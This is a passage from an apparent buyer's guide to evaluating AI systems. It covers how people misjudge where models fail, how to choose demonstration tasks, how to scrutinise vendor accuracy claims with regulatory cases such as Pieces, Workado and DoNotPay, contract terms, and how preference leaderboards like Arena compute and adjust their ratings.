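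The differences at 99% are tiny, however, and it is easy to read too much into them. At that level, the score is almost entirely people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong, which was just under 40% for every model. The score doesn't account for GPT-4 making fewer errors. It is safer to conclude that the stronger models' errors were no easier to foresee than the weaker models'.

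### Human projection

Human projection is the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI system. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) models how this assumption shapes beliefs. The model starts from how people judge one another. People assume that someone with more ability in a field is more likely to succeed at a task, and that success is less likely on harder tasks. They therefore treat success on a hard task as strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy task as strong evidence of low ability.

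Suppose a buyer thinks an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. The success rates below are invented, and the last column follows from Bayes' rule.

| What the buyer sees | How often a strong agent does this | How often a weak agent does this | Chance that the agent is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a hard task | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| Success on an easy task | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Failure on a hard task | 40% | 80% | 33% |
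| Failure on an easy task | 5% | 20% | 20% |

The buyer then uses this belief about ability to predict success on every other task. For people this is sensible, and examiners score standardised tests on similar assumptions. The trouble comes from deciding which tasks are hard for an AI system. Dreyfuss and Raux assume that people mix the system's real difficulty with the difficulty for humans:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × real difficulty for the AI

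Here λ (lambda) is the degree of projection. At 0 the buyer sees the system as it is, and at 1 the buyer treats it as a person.

To test the model, the researchers took 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test and measured each one's human difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, including ones that nearly everybody could do.

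The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest. Their average estimate, 80%, was almost exactly right. They knew how often ChatGPT would fail but had a poor idea of which problems it would fail on, and a buyer deciding which tasks to hand over needs to know where it will fail.

Participants also learned from single results as the model predicts. Seeing ChatGPT solve a hard problem raised their expectations more than seeing it solve an easy one, with an estimated difference of about 13 percentage points between the hardest and easiest problems shown. Seeing it fail on an easy problem lowered their expectations more than seeing it fail on a hard one, but by a smaller margin of about 5 points.

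### All or nothing

Someone who projects fully assumes that an AI system that beats people at hard problems must be more able than people, and so must beat them at easy problems too. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that such a person cannot settle on using the system for only some tasks, however much evidence they see, even when that is the best choice.

In one experiment, 117 people each made 60 decisions about whether to give a maths problem to a human or to an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. Half of the participants were shown the AI as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others saw a "black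 box" and a description without human terms.

At the end, participants decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind. Of those who had met Morgan, 34% gave all twenty to the AI, compared with 15% of those who had seen the black box. The best choice was made by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group. In an earlier and larger sample, the black box also made participants less likely to give the AI every problem, but it did not make the best choice more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants in that sample had misjudged which problems people find hard. The second sample was told the problems' school level.

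Full adoption here would produce about 13.2 correct answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 under the best policy and 10.1 for using people alone. It would fall further short of the best policy wherever the system was much worse than people at the easy work. Fluent, conversational prose may also make a system seem human and so encourage projection, but the experiment changed the name, picture, description and typing effect together and did not vary the prose by itself.

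Projection extends to decisions that have no right answer. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) had 300 people make choices such as how much to bet on a gamble or give to a stranger, then predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also expected GPT-4o to choose much as they had, and those with more experience of AI predicted no better. An importer who lets a system negotiate with carriers may therefore expect it to accept the same risks the importer would.

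He and colleagues also show in theory that improving a system can leave such users worse off. Suppose a buyer notices only half of the distance between the system's choices and their own wishes, and would rather have no system than one that seems more than 10 units off. At a true distance of 21, the system seems 10.5 units off and the buyer rejects it. An improved version at 19 seems 9.5 units off, so the buyer adopts it and ends up with choices 19 units from what they wanted. The experiment did not test this, but as in the arithmetic and calculus example, the better system does harm because people use it more than they should.

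### Rejecting a good system over an odd mistake

Projection also makes people reject systems that would serve them well. Dreyfuss and Raux studied Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to answers that people have checked, so when it errs, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one, or it might discuss the best brand of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

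The researchers found pairs of real conversations in which parents rated the two answers equally useless but considered one a much more reasonable misunderstanding. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. About half of the parents saw reasonable mistakes, and the rest saw odd ones.

Odd mistakes lowered parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than reasonable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. At the end, parents could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of articles. Of those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen odd ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (roughly 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (roughly 6) used it, so the evidence on actual use is limited.

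Users generally found Dewey's answers very useful, so parents who gave up on it over the baby food were probably losing a good source of advice. The same buyer can make both errors, giving one system too much work after a brilliant answer and dismissing another after a silly one. Dreyfuss and Raux do not call projection irrational, because someone who knows little about a system needs a starting point, and human difficulty is a natural one. How badly projection misleads buyers depends on how closely the tasks a system gets wrong match the ones people find hard.

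### How far beliefs move

A longer demonstration would help if buyers took full account of what they saw. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, with 240 people and 7,200 trials. Participants worked on three tasks, in varying order, with an AI assistant whose answers were scripted to be right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning trips and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, learned the correct answer, and estimated the assistant's chance of being right next time.

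Under Bayes' rule, how much an estimate should change depends on how firmly the person holds it. Suppose someone gives the assistant an 80% chance of answering correctly, and holds that estimate as firmly as if they had seen it get 8 out of 10 answers right. After one wrong answer the tally is 8 out of 11, so the estimate should fall by about 7 points, to 73%. Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only by about half as much as Bayes' rule requires, which in this case would leave them at about 76%.

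Participants' beliefs about the assistant's accuracy also carried over between tasks. When they finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher, they began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although the assistant's accuracy on one task was unrelated to its accuracy on the other. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational. That was right for this experiment but seems too strict for real products, since a model that is good at one kind of work is often good at others. Higher estimates also led people to hand over more decisions to the assistant.

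Slow updating is consistent with the parents' strong reaction to odd mistakes, because people can give evidence too little weight overall and still give a silly mistake more weight than an ordinary one. Biswas and colleagues measured how far beliefs moved on average, compared with a calculated ideal, whereas Dreyfuss and Raux compared the effects of two kinds of mistake. Participants in the delegation study learned the correct answer every time, but non-expert buyers often do not.

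### Whether current systems are still uneven

Apart from the scripted assistant and Dewey, the systems in these experiments were language models from 2022 to 2024. Current models would get nearly all of the school maths problems right, but they have not become good at everything, so generalizing from a few answers is still not safe.

AI models' abilities remain uneven, though their weak spots have changed. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tested seven models on about 100 software tasks written by experts. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but their scores on individual tasks had a correlation of only 0.42. On 14 tasks their scores differed by at least 40 percentage points, with Claude ahead on 8 and GPT on 6. A buyer who saw both models attempt just one of those tasks could easily misjudge how they compare overall.

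A model can also lead in one field and trail in another. GPT-6 Astra led the research group Epoch AI's overall index and set a record in mathematics, but it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In October 2026, Epoch tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best models averaged 65% on Epoch's marking scheme (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in a November round that included newer models, none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of employees, not even the two that lead its overall index.

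AI models still fail at some tasks people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports that models from several companies fail elementary tasks, or solve one and fail a closely related one. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on visual tasks such as counting regions in a picture, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 3.5%. Newer models have since replaced both. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) finds that the gaps in the latest Claude model are no longer about simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. If so, a buyer is less likely to notice them in a short demonstration.

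A system with a high average score can also do badly on a set of tasks. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the best of three models averaged 88.4% on 615 questions based on business cases. On 43 of the questions, or 7%, none of the three scored above 70%. Someone who drew five of the 615 questions at random would have about a 70% chance of missing all 43, and someone who drew ten would still have a 48% chance. A buyer would need to draw about 42 questions to have a 95% chance of getting at least one of the 43.

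### Choosing demonstration tasks

The buyer should choose the tasks, because a vendor will show what the system does well, and success at something people find hard raises expectations most. Ideally, the buyer lists the tasks before seeing the system and includes everything staff might hand over if the demonstration goes well. For the importer, that means invoices and letters as well as duty rates. In the calculus example, a firm with such a list would have tried single-variable calculus before relying on model B for it.

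A non-expert also needs tasks with known answers. The importer can choose shipments from last year whose rate customs has already settled, and give the system the original papers without the outcome. A broker could supply answers for a few more.

Easy tasks belong on the list because buyers tend to skip them. After watching a system classify an industrial chemical, few people would think to ask it to add up an invoice, yet success at the first does not guarantee success at the second. Models can solve one problem and fail a near copy, so it helps to try each routine task in several versions and run some of them twice. Hard tasks belong on the list too, because a system that slips on easy work may still be the best choice for difficult work, as ChatGPT was for the high-school problems.

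Unusual tasks can expose gaps that typical ones miss. The importer might include goods a customer has returned, a product that seems to fit two tariff codes, or a question about a form that does not exist. The question about the form is useful because a system may invent details, as Gemini did when it listed changes to an imaginary UNESCO charter, and anyone can mark the answer without knowing customs law.

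Before the demonstration, the buyer should write down how many tasks of each kind the system is likely to get right, then count how many it does get right, keeping a separate count for each kind. The count corrects for the tendency to revise expectations too little, and separating the kinds makes the buyer less likely to trust the duty rates because the letters were good. If the system gets nine out of ten letters right but only five out of ten duty rates, the importer can use it for letters alone.

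Buyers should weigh mistakes by the harm they would cause, not by how foolish they look. A letter to customs that discusses baby food is alarming, but whoever signs it will notice. A duty rate of 6% where the true rate is 16% looks ordinary and may go through unnoticed.

These suggestions are based on errors that the experiments found, but no experiment tested whether following the suggestions helps buyers choose better systems. Twenty well-chosen tasks can be enough to rule out a poor system, but showing that a good one is reliable takes a larger test with a pass mark set in advance.

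## Reading a vendor's capability claims

A capability claim is a vendor's statement of what its system can do or how well it does it, such as "Saves your team hours" or "98% accurate". Vendors usually test their systems on far more questions than a buyer can fit into a demonstration, but the buyer may see only one figure from those tests, in a brochure or on a form. A figure seems more trustworthy than a claim like "Saves your team hours", and someone can at least check it. But a percentage is also a specific detail, and the novices in Bower and colleagues' study credited specific details whether or not they were true.

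### Taking a claim apart

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, quote a vendor that told US local governments its product had "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer learns little from this except that the vendor did the testing.

| Question | What the phrase reveals | What the buyer still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Which task? | The system gives responses | What the questions were about and how hard they were |
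| Whose data? | Nothing | Where the questions came from, and whether the system had already met them in training |
| What counts as correct? | Nothing | Who judged the responses, and how they treated half-right answers and refusals |
| How many cases? | Nothing | The number of questions, in total and of each kind |
| Who tested? | The vendor | Whether the testers had also built the system, and whether any outsider repeated the test |
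| Which version? | Nothing | The date of the test and what the vendor has changed since |
| Compared with what? | Nothing | How staff, a rival product or a simple rule would do on the same questions |

These details can change the figure a good deal even when the vendor has counted honestly. For example, if a vendor asks its system 100 questions about customs duty, and the system answers 72 correctly, answers 8 wrongly and declines the other 20, it is right on 90% of the questions it answers but only 72% of the questions it is asked. An importer with a broker on call may be happy with a system that declines when unsure, but needs both figures to estimate how often the broker will have to step in.

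The mix of questions matters as much. A system that gets 98% of routine questions and 58% of unusual ones right will score 90% on a test where 80% of the questions are routine. If 60% of the importer's questions are unusual, it will get only 74% right.

If a claimed accuracy of 90% means 9 right answers out of 10, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. With 90 out of 100 the range is 83% to 94%, and with 900 out of 1,000 it is 88% to 92%. These are 95% confidence intervals, and they assume that the test questions are a random sample of the ones the system will face. Comparing the score with that of a simple rule can matter more than the number of test questions. For example, if 88% of the shipments in the test were free of duty, a rule that always answers "no duty" would score 88%.

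Internal testing still has some value, since the vendor knows the system best and has good reason to find its faults before customers do. But if staff fix the failures they find on a set of questions and then report the score on those same questions, that score will be higher than the system would get on new ones, even if no one intends to mislead. Scores based on users' votes or satisfaction ratings measure what people liked, not how often the system was right.

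### What vendors wrote on a standard form

The 90% claim comes from the AI FactSheet, a form that many US public bodies use to question vendors. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments formed in 2023, wrote it. The form has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a system's purpose, training data, performance and governance. The coalition now has more than 600 public-sector members and keeps a searchable registry of completed forms. Its reviewers mostly check that a form is complete, leaving each government to judge whether the answers are accurate.

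Kuehnert and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, analysed 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies, for about 20 hours in all. Two researchers independently scored the forms from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure) and settled disagreements by discussion. The scale came from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit.

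Vendors did best at describing what their systems were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score in that category. Vendors reported no performance results on 21 forms, although 18 of those forms mentioned a metric. Some named standard measures such as word error rate, the share of words that a speech-recognition system gets wrong. Vendors that did report results often described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary", and none had used a public dataset, which would have let buyers compare products.

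Vendors' answers about training data scored about as badly. On 22 forms, the answer got the lowest score. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images", without saying of what. Answers on ten more forms got the middle score, usually for naming a type of data, such as past permit files from city governments, without saying which cities. When the form asked about responsible-AI policies, many vendors left the space blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was in progress.

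The answers were generally relevant and coherent, so a reader could think the vendor had dealt with each question. When asked about performance, one vendor reported cutting report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. That is useful to a city manager counting staff hours, but a system that writes reports quickly can still make many errors in them.

The scores measure what vendors disclosed, not how well their products work. A vendor that left out its results may have had excellent ones. The sample also came from vendors who had joined a scheme that asks for disclosure. Vendors who avoid such schemes may disclose less, though some may tell a customer more in private than they would publish in a registry.

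### Why vendors leave the details out

Many of the vendors saw the form partly as advertising. Anyone can search the registry, so a city may first learn of a product from its form, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some officials encouraged this. A finance specialist at one city said they did not want to get technical about how the AI worked and only wanted to know how it solved the problem.

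Vendors also worried that their answers could reach competitors, because US public-records laws let outsiders request documents that a company gives to a government. They were especially protective of their prompts and their methods of adapting models. Small firms without legal departments felt most exposed. Other vendors could not answer because they had built their products on a model from a company such as OpenAI and did not know what data had gone into it.

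These reasons justify withholding some things, but not all of them apply to test results. A competitor gains little from learning that a vendor tried 400 questions from three cities and had two permit officers mark the answers. A firm that sells a product built on someone else's model can test that product without knowing what data the model was trained on. Legal risk better explains missing figures, because a precise claim gives a dissatisfied customer or a regulator something to disprove, while "high accuracy" does not.

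Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the form is not much use as a stand-alone assessment but works well as the start of a conversation. One vendor wrote that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". That doesn't help a buyer compare products, but an official can respond by describing the city's use and asking again. A privacy specialist described a vendor that answered openly, if imperfectly, because it trusted that the questions were not a trap. The researchers advise the coalition not to certify quality from the forms alone, and governments to add audits, pilots or tests of their own.

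This seems right, but a conversation with a salesperson can also produce more fluent assurance without more evidence. The seven questions help because most have short factual answers. A buyer can put them in writing and offer to keep the replies confidential, which removes some of the vendor's reasons for being vague. A public body may be unable to promise confidentiality. A vendor that still cannot say how many cases it tested probably has no test worth relying on.

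Some agencies in the study resorted to certificates, such as SOC 2 reports or ISO standards, as a sign of sound practice. The certificates vendors usually offer cover areas such as information security. They are worth having, but a system that stores a patient's record safely can still summarise it wrongly.

### One severe error in 100,000

Regulators' cases show that a precise, confident figure can be far from the evidence behind it. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. At least four large Texas hospitals used it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical" hallucination rate below 0.001% and a "severe" hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000, which is the same number. A hallucination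 is false or misleading content that a model presents as fact.

A buyer with no medical training could have questioned this claim. To be 95% sure that an error rate is below 1 in 100,000, someone has to check about 300,000 summaries and find no errors. At five minutes each, that takes 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about twelve people. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a check, but a hospital needed to know how many of them anyone had checked and how. If software did the checking, the hospital also needed to know how often it missed an error.

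An error rate depends on the unit the vendor counts. If a vendor reports one severe error per 100,000 sentences and each summary has 20 sentences, as many as one summary in 5,000 could contain a severe error. The rate also depends on the definition of "severe", because a vendor that decides which errors are severe can lower the rate by moving errors into a milder class.

The Texas attorney general investigated and said in September 2024 that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied this. *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, in The HIPAA Journal, reports the company's response that it had stated its error rate accurately and that no industry-wide system existed for classifying such errors by risk. The settlement did not establish the true rate. If the company is right that no shared system exists,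 buyers have more reason to ask how a vendor defines an error, because they can't interpret the rate without that definition.

The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise that a company makes to the state of Texas and files with a court. It imposed no penalty, although the state's consumer law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024). For five years, Pieces must explain what any metric it advertises means and how it was calculated. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* adds that the company may instead have an outside auditor substantiate the metric. Pieces must also tell customers what kinds of data and models went into its products, the products' purpose and known limits, and which misuses make errors more likely. Whichever side's account is correct,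 a hospital is better off with these disclosures than with the original figure.

### 98% of what?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces federal law against deceptive business practices, brought a case about whether a vendor's accuracy claim applied to its users' data. Workado sold a tool meant to detect whether a person or an AI system had written a text. The company claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. Its users mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other web content. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing, and it was right about 53% of the time on non-academic text written by AI.

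A detector could score 98% on student essays and 53% on product descriptions, and only the second figure would matter to a marketing firm. Workado's customers couldn't see such a difference from the claim. They were buying the tool because they couldn't tell AI writing from human writing themselves, so they would have struggled to notice its mistakes.

The same questions apply to the 53% figure. The FTC's press release described it as the tool's accuracy on general-purpose content and compared the product to a coin toss. The legal analysis describes it as accuracy on AI-written text. If the test contained only such text, 53% is the share of AI writing that the tool correctly identified, and it does not measure how often the tool mislabeled human writing as AI-written. Mislabeling human writing may be the more harmful error if a firm uses the tool to decide whether to pay a freelancer.

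The FTC approved the final order against Workado on 28 August 2025 (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*). Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. It must keep that evidence and post a description of it on its website within a day of making a claim. It also had to email customers about the settlement. None of the order's nine provisions requires a payment, but each violation of a final order can bring a penalty of up to $53,088. Most of the order lasts 20 years.

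### A lawyer nobody had compared with lawyers

DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", a subscription service that drafted legal letters and court documents and helped people appeal parking tickets. The FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024) quotes the company's promise of "ironclad" demand letters. The company's website also carried a quotation, credited to the *Los Angeles Times*, that called the robot's abilities astonishingly similar to a human lawyer's. Ferguson (2024), then an FTC commissioner, pointed out in a statement on the case that the quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog the newspaper hosts for young people.

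Although the claim has no number in it, "like a lawyer" implies that somebody compared the service with a lawyer. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether its service performed at a lawyer's level, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The FTC was alleging that the company had no basis for its promise, which could be true even if some of the documents were good.

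The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The company needs competent and reliable evidence to claim that its service works like a human lawyer or does any professional's job. The order defines such evidence as tests, studies or other evidence that draw on the expertise of professionals in the field. Qualified people must have produced it objectively, using methods that the profession accepts as accurate. DoNotPay must also keep the evidence for its claims and any test, study or complaint that casts doubt on them. Like Pieces, it settled without admitting the allegations.

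The definition is useful to a buyer but leaves much open to dispute. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for reliable evidence about AI performance are still developing, and expects them to require information about both testing and training. For a customs system, the order's wording suggests that customs specialists should design the test or mark the answers. If the vendor's engineers only compared the answers with what they found online, the evidence would be much weaker.

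### US enforcement since the end of 2025

Enforcement has continued even though the federal government wants fewer restrictions on AI. In May 2026 the FTC announced settlements with Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms over their "Active Listening" service. The firms had told their small-business customers that AI picked out relevant conversations from people's smart devices and used them to target local advertisements. The FTC alleged that the service collected no voice data (Radio & Television Business Report, *FTC*). Cox is to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each, with the money going to Cox's customers (PPC Land, *FTC orders Cox Media Group to pay $880,000*). The FTC (2026) made the orders final on 27 August.

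On 22 December 2025 the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce false product reviews. The agency decided that the facts alleged against Rytr did not break the law and that the order did not benefit consumers. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the decision as the agency's first step in carrying out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Under that plan, the FTC is to review all its final orders and seek to change any that unduly burden AI innovation.

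The review also covers the Workado and DoNotPay orders, but the reasoning in Rytr's case does not easily apply to them. The case against Rytr concerned what customers might do with its product, while the other two concerned the companies' claims about how well their products worked. When the FTC set aside the Rytr order, it said it would still pursue those who "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI", as quoted in Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*. The FTC had also approved Workado's final order a month after the Action Plan appeared.

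A newer FTC proposal, from mid-2026, concerns accuracy in another sense. Under it, companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws could be deceiving consumers (Law360, *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*). Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that this would make the government an arbiter of truth, and urge the agency to concentrate on protecting consumers. The dispute is mainly about who may shape what models write, so it is unlikely to help an importer find out what a claim of 90% accuracy is based on.

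Buyers can't count on regulators to protect them in time. DoNotPay's customers heard about the settlement in 2025, up to four years after subscribing. Cox began selling Active Listening in 2023, three years before it settled. Regulators also tend to pursue claims that have almost no evidence to support them. They are less likely to notice a vendor that tested its product on 50 easy questions and advertises the result, but a buyer could still lose money on that product.

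### What public buyers require

Some governments ask for evidence before or during a contract. In memorandum M-25-22 of April 2025, the White House's budget office tells US federal agencies to test proposed AI systems before awarding a contract, where practicable, and to provide for monitoring of performance afterwards. The memorandum replaced one from 2024, and public buyers should check whether it has since been replaced too. The European Union has published voluntary model clauses for public bodies that buy AI. Under these clauses, an annex to the contract sets out the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them.

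Both approaches go further than an open-ended form, because the agency sees the system work or the supplier commits to a figure. Rules can also set the measure. As Kuehnert and colleagues note, New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires auditors to calculate bias using a ratio that compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. Two vendors' figures then measure the same thing, though it may not be what a particular buyer cares about. The EU's AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, but it is an open question whether vendors disclose more when the law compels them or just write more carefully.

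### Turning a claim into an obligation

A private buyer can do much of this by contract. Many standard software contracts state that the written agreement replaces everything the parties said before it, and disclaim any promise about performance. An importer who signs one may find that the 90% claim in the brochure is not part of the agreement. The first step is therefore to put the claim and its conditions in the contract.

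For the importer, the term might require the system to give the correct duty rate for at least 90% of 300 shipments drawn at random from last year's customs entries. A broker accepted by both sides would judge the answers, and declining to answer would count as an error. The pass mark should allow for chance, because a system that is right exactly 90% of the time would fail nearly half of such tests.

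The contract should also include a remedy in case the system falls short. Suppose the system handles 1,000 shipments a year, each wrong rate costs the importer $200, and the annual fee is $20,000. At 90% accuracy, errors cost $20,000 a year, and at 80% they cost $40,000. A credit is a common remedy for poor service, but one worth 10% of the fee would cover only $2,000 of the extra $20,000. A small firm may benefit more from the right to leave without penalty and recover the unused part of the fee, and a vendor may accept this more readily than liability for every wrong rate.

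The enforcement orders contain wording that a buyer's lawyer could adapt:

- The vendor defines each performance figure it quotes and explains how it calculated the figure, as Pieces must.
- The vendor keeps the evidence for its claims and gives the buyer a description of it, as Workado must do for the public.
- People qualified in the field design or evaluate the tests, and the vendor also keeps results that count against its claims, as in the DoNotPay order. A buyer would want the right to see those results.

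None of these orders fully addresses changes to the product. A vendor can replace the underlying model overnight, leaving the buyer with last year's test results for a system it no longer has. On one GovAI form, the vendor wrote only that updates occurred "frequently". The contract can require notice of any significant change, a repeat of the agreed test, and a period in which the buyer may stay on the old version or leave. It can also let the buyer check a sample of live output every few months, since staff's questions will change even if the system does not.

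A vendor may have honest reasons to refuse some of this, since performance depends partly on the buyer's documents and on how staff word their questions, which the vendor doesn't control. The two sides can often solve this by agreeing on the test materials and instructions in advance, so that the vendor promises a result only under those conditions. If the vendor still won't commit to 90% on any agreed test, the importer has reason to plan on a lower figure.

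A small firm buying a standard subscription from a large company can rarely change the contract. It can still send the seven questions by email and keep the answers, take a monthly plan instead of an annual one, and test the system on its own shipments before the first renewal.

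## Interpreting satisfaction scores and preference leaderboards

Before signing a contract, the importer lets ten employees use the customs system for a month. They rate it 4.4 out of 5 on average and ask to keep it. Ratings like this and votes between two answers are approval scores, which measure how much users like an answer or a system. These scores can show that people found a system quick, clear and pleasant to use, but staff can't mark an answer down for an error they haven't noticed.

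Suppose the system gave 400 duty rates during the pilot, 40 of them wrong, and staff noticed one error in ten. They would have noticed 4 errors. If another system had got only 10 of the 400 rates wrong, they would have noticed 1. The first system makes four times as many errors, but both would have seemed right at least 99% of the time, and the first could easily get the higher rating if staff found it more agreeable.

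Vendors also advertise their models' rankings in public votes. Millions of votes give a more precise score than ratings from ten employees, but the score still measures what people like.

### From votes to ratings

The best-known public vote began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a free website that grew out of the research group LMSYS. It later became a company, first named LMArena and now Arena. Chiang et al. (2024) describe the procedure in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after that do not count towards the rankings.

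Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from paired comparisons. Each AI model gets one number, and the difference between two numbers gives the chance that a voter will prefer one model's answer to the other's:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

The constant 400 in the rating formula only sets the scale, which resembles the one for chess ratings. Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance, and one with a 400-point lead has a 91% chance.

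A computer finds the ratings by searching for the numbers that make the actual votes most likely. Suppose A wins 60 of its 100 votes against B, and B wins 64 of its 100 against C. A's rating is then about 70 points above B's, and B's is 100 above C's. The method uses the 170-point difference between A and C to predict that A would win about 73% of votes against C, even if no visitor ever compared the two. The site can therefore rank hundreds of models without pairing each one with every other.

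On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, 7 ahead of the second model and 26 ahead of the tenth. By the formula, it would win about 51% of votes against the second model and 54% against the tenth. A vendor can truthfully advertise a product as built on "the number one model" even though voters would choose the tenth almost as often.

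When models have fewer votes, even their order is uncertain. Arena publishes a rank spread, which gives the best and worst places a model could hold given the margin of error. In a December 2025 table from LMArena's *Text Arena*, the top-listed model had only 179 votes and a rank spread from 1st to 38th.

### What votes leave out

The formula has no term for whether an answer is right, so the more accurate model can lose. Votes still contain some information about correctness, because visitors sometimes know the answer or spot a mistake. Chiang et al. found that visitors' votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

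Suppose model A is right 90% of the time and writes plainly, while model B is right 80% of the time and writes more attractively. Voters notice one error in five. If they notice an error in only one of the two answers, they vote for the other. Otherwise, they choose B's answer 60% of the time. B then wins 58% of the votes and finishes about 59 Elo points ahead, although it is wrong twice as often. Even if voters noticed every error, B would win 52% of the votes, because both answers are right in 72% of the pairs and voters would choose between those based on the writing.

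The mix of questions affects the ranking too. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that asks people to compare two answers during their ordinary chats. Most of the questions needed no more than a high-school or undergraduate education, and only 4% were reasoning tasks. Versions of Claude that spent longer reasoning did better on difficult questions, but such questions were too rare to give those versions a consistent advantage overall. A score like this would also give little weight to an importer's hardest classification problems.

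Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in November 2025 the company added a ranking for expert-level questions, which make up 5.5% of all questions, and others for fields such as law and government. These rankings are closer to many buyers' work, but they are also based on votes.

### Controlling for length and formatting

In August 2024 the site's operators tried to separate what voters liked about the writing from what they liked about the content. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four variables to the Bradley-Terry model: an answer's length and its numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. In simplified form:

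log-odds that A beats B = A's strength − B's strength + sum over the four features of (weight × difference between the answers)

The weights show how much each feature sways voters, and the strengths show how the models would compare if their answers matched on all four. LMSYS measured each difference relative to the total:

difference in length = (A's length − B's length) ÷ (A's length + B's length)

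When the difference in length is divided by the combined length, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33.

After putting the four features on a common scale, LMSYS found a weight of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on that scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, one more unit of length would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to 56%, while one more unit of lists would raise it to less than 51%. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

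The adjustment moved some models a long way:

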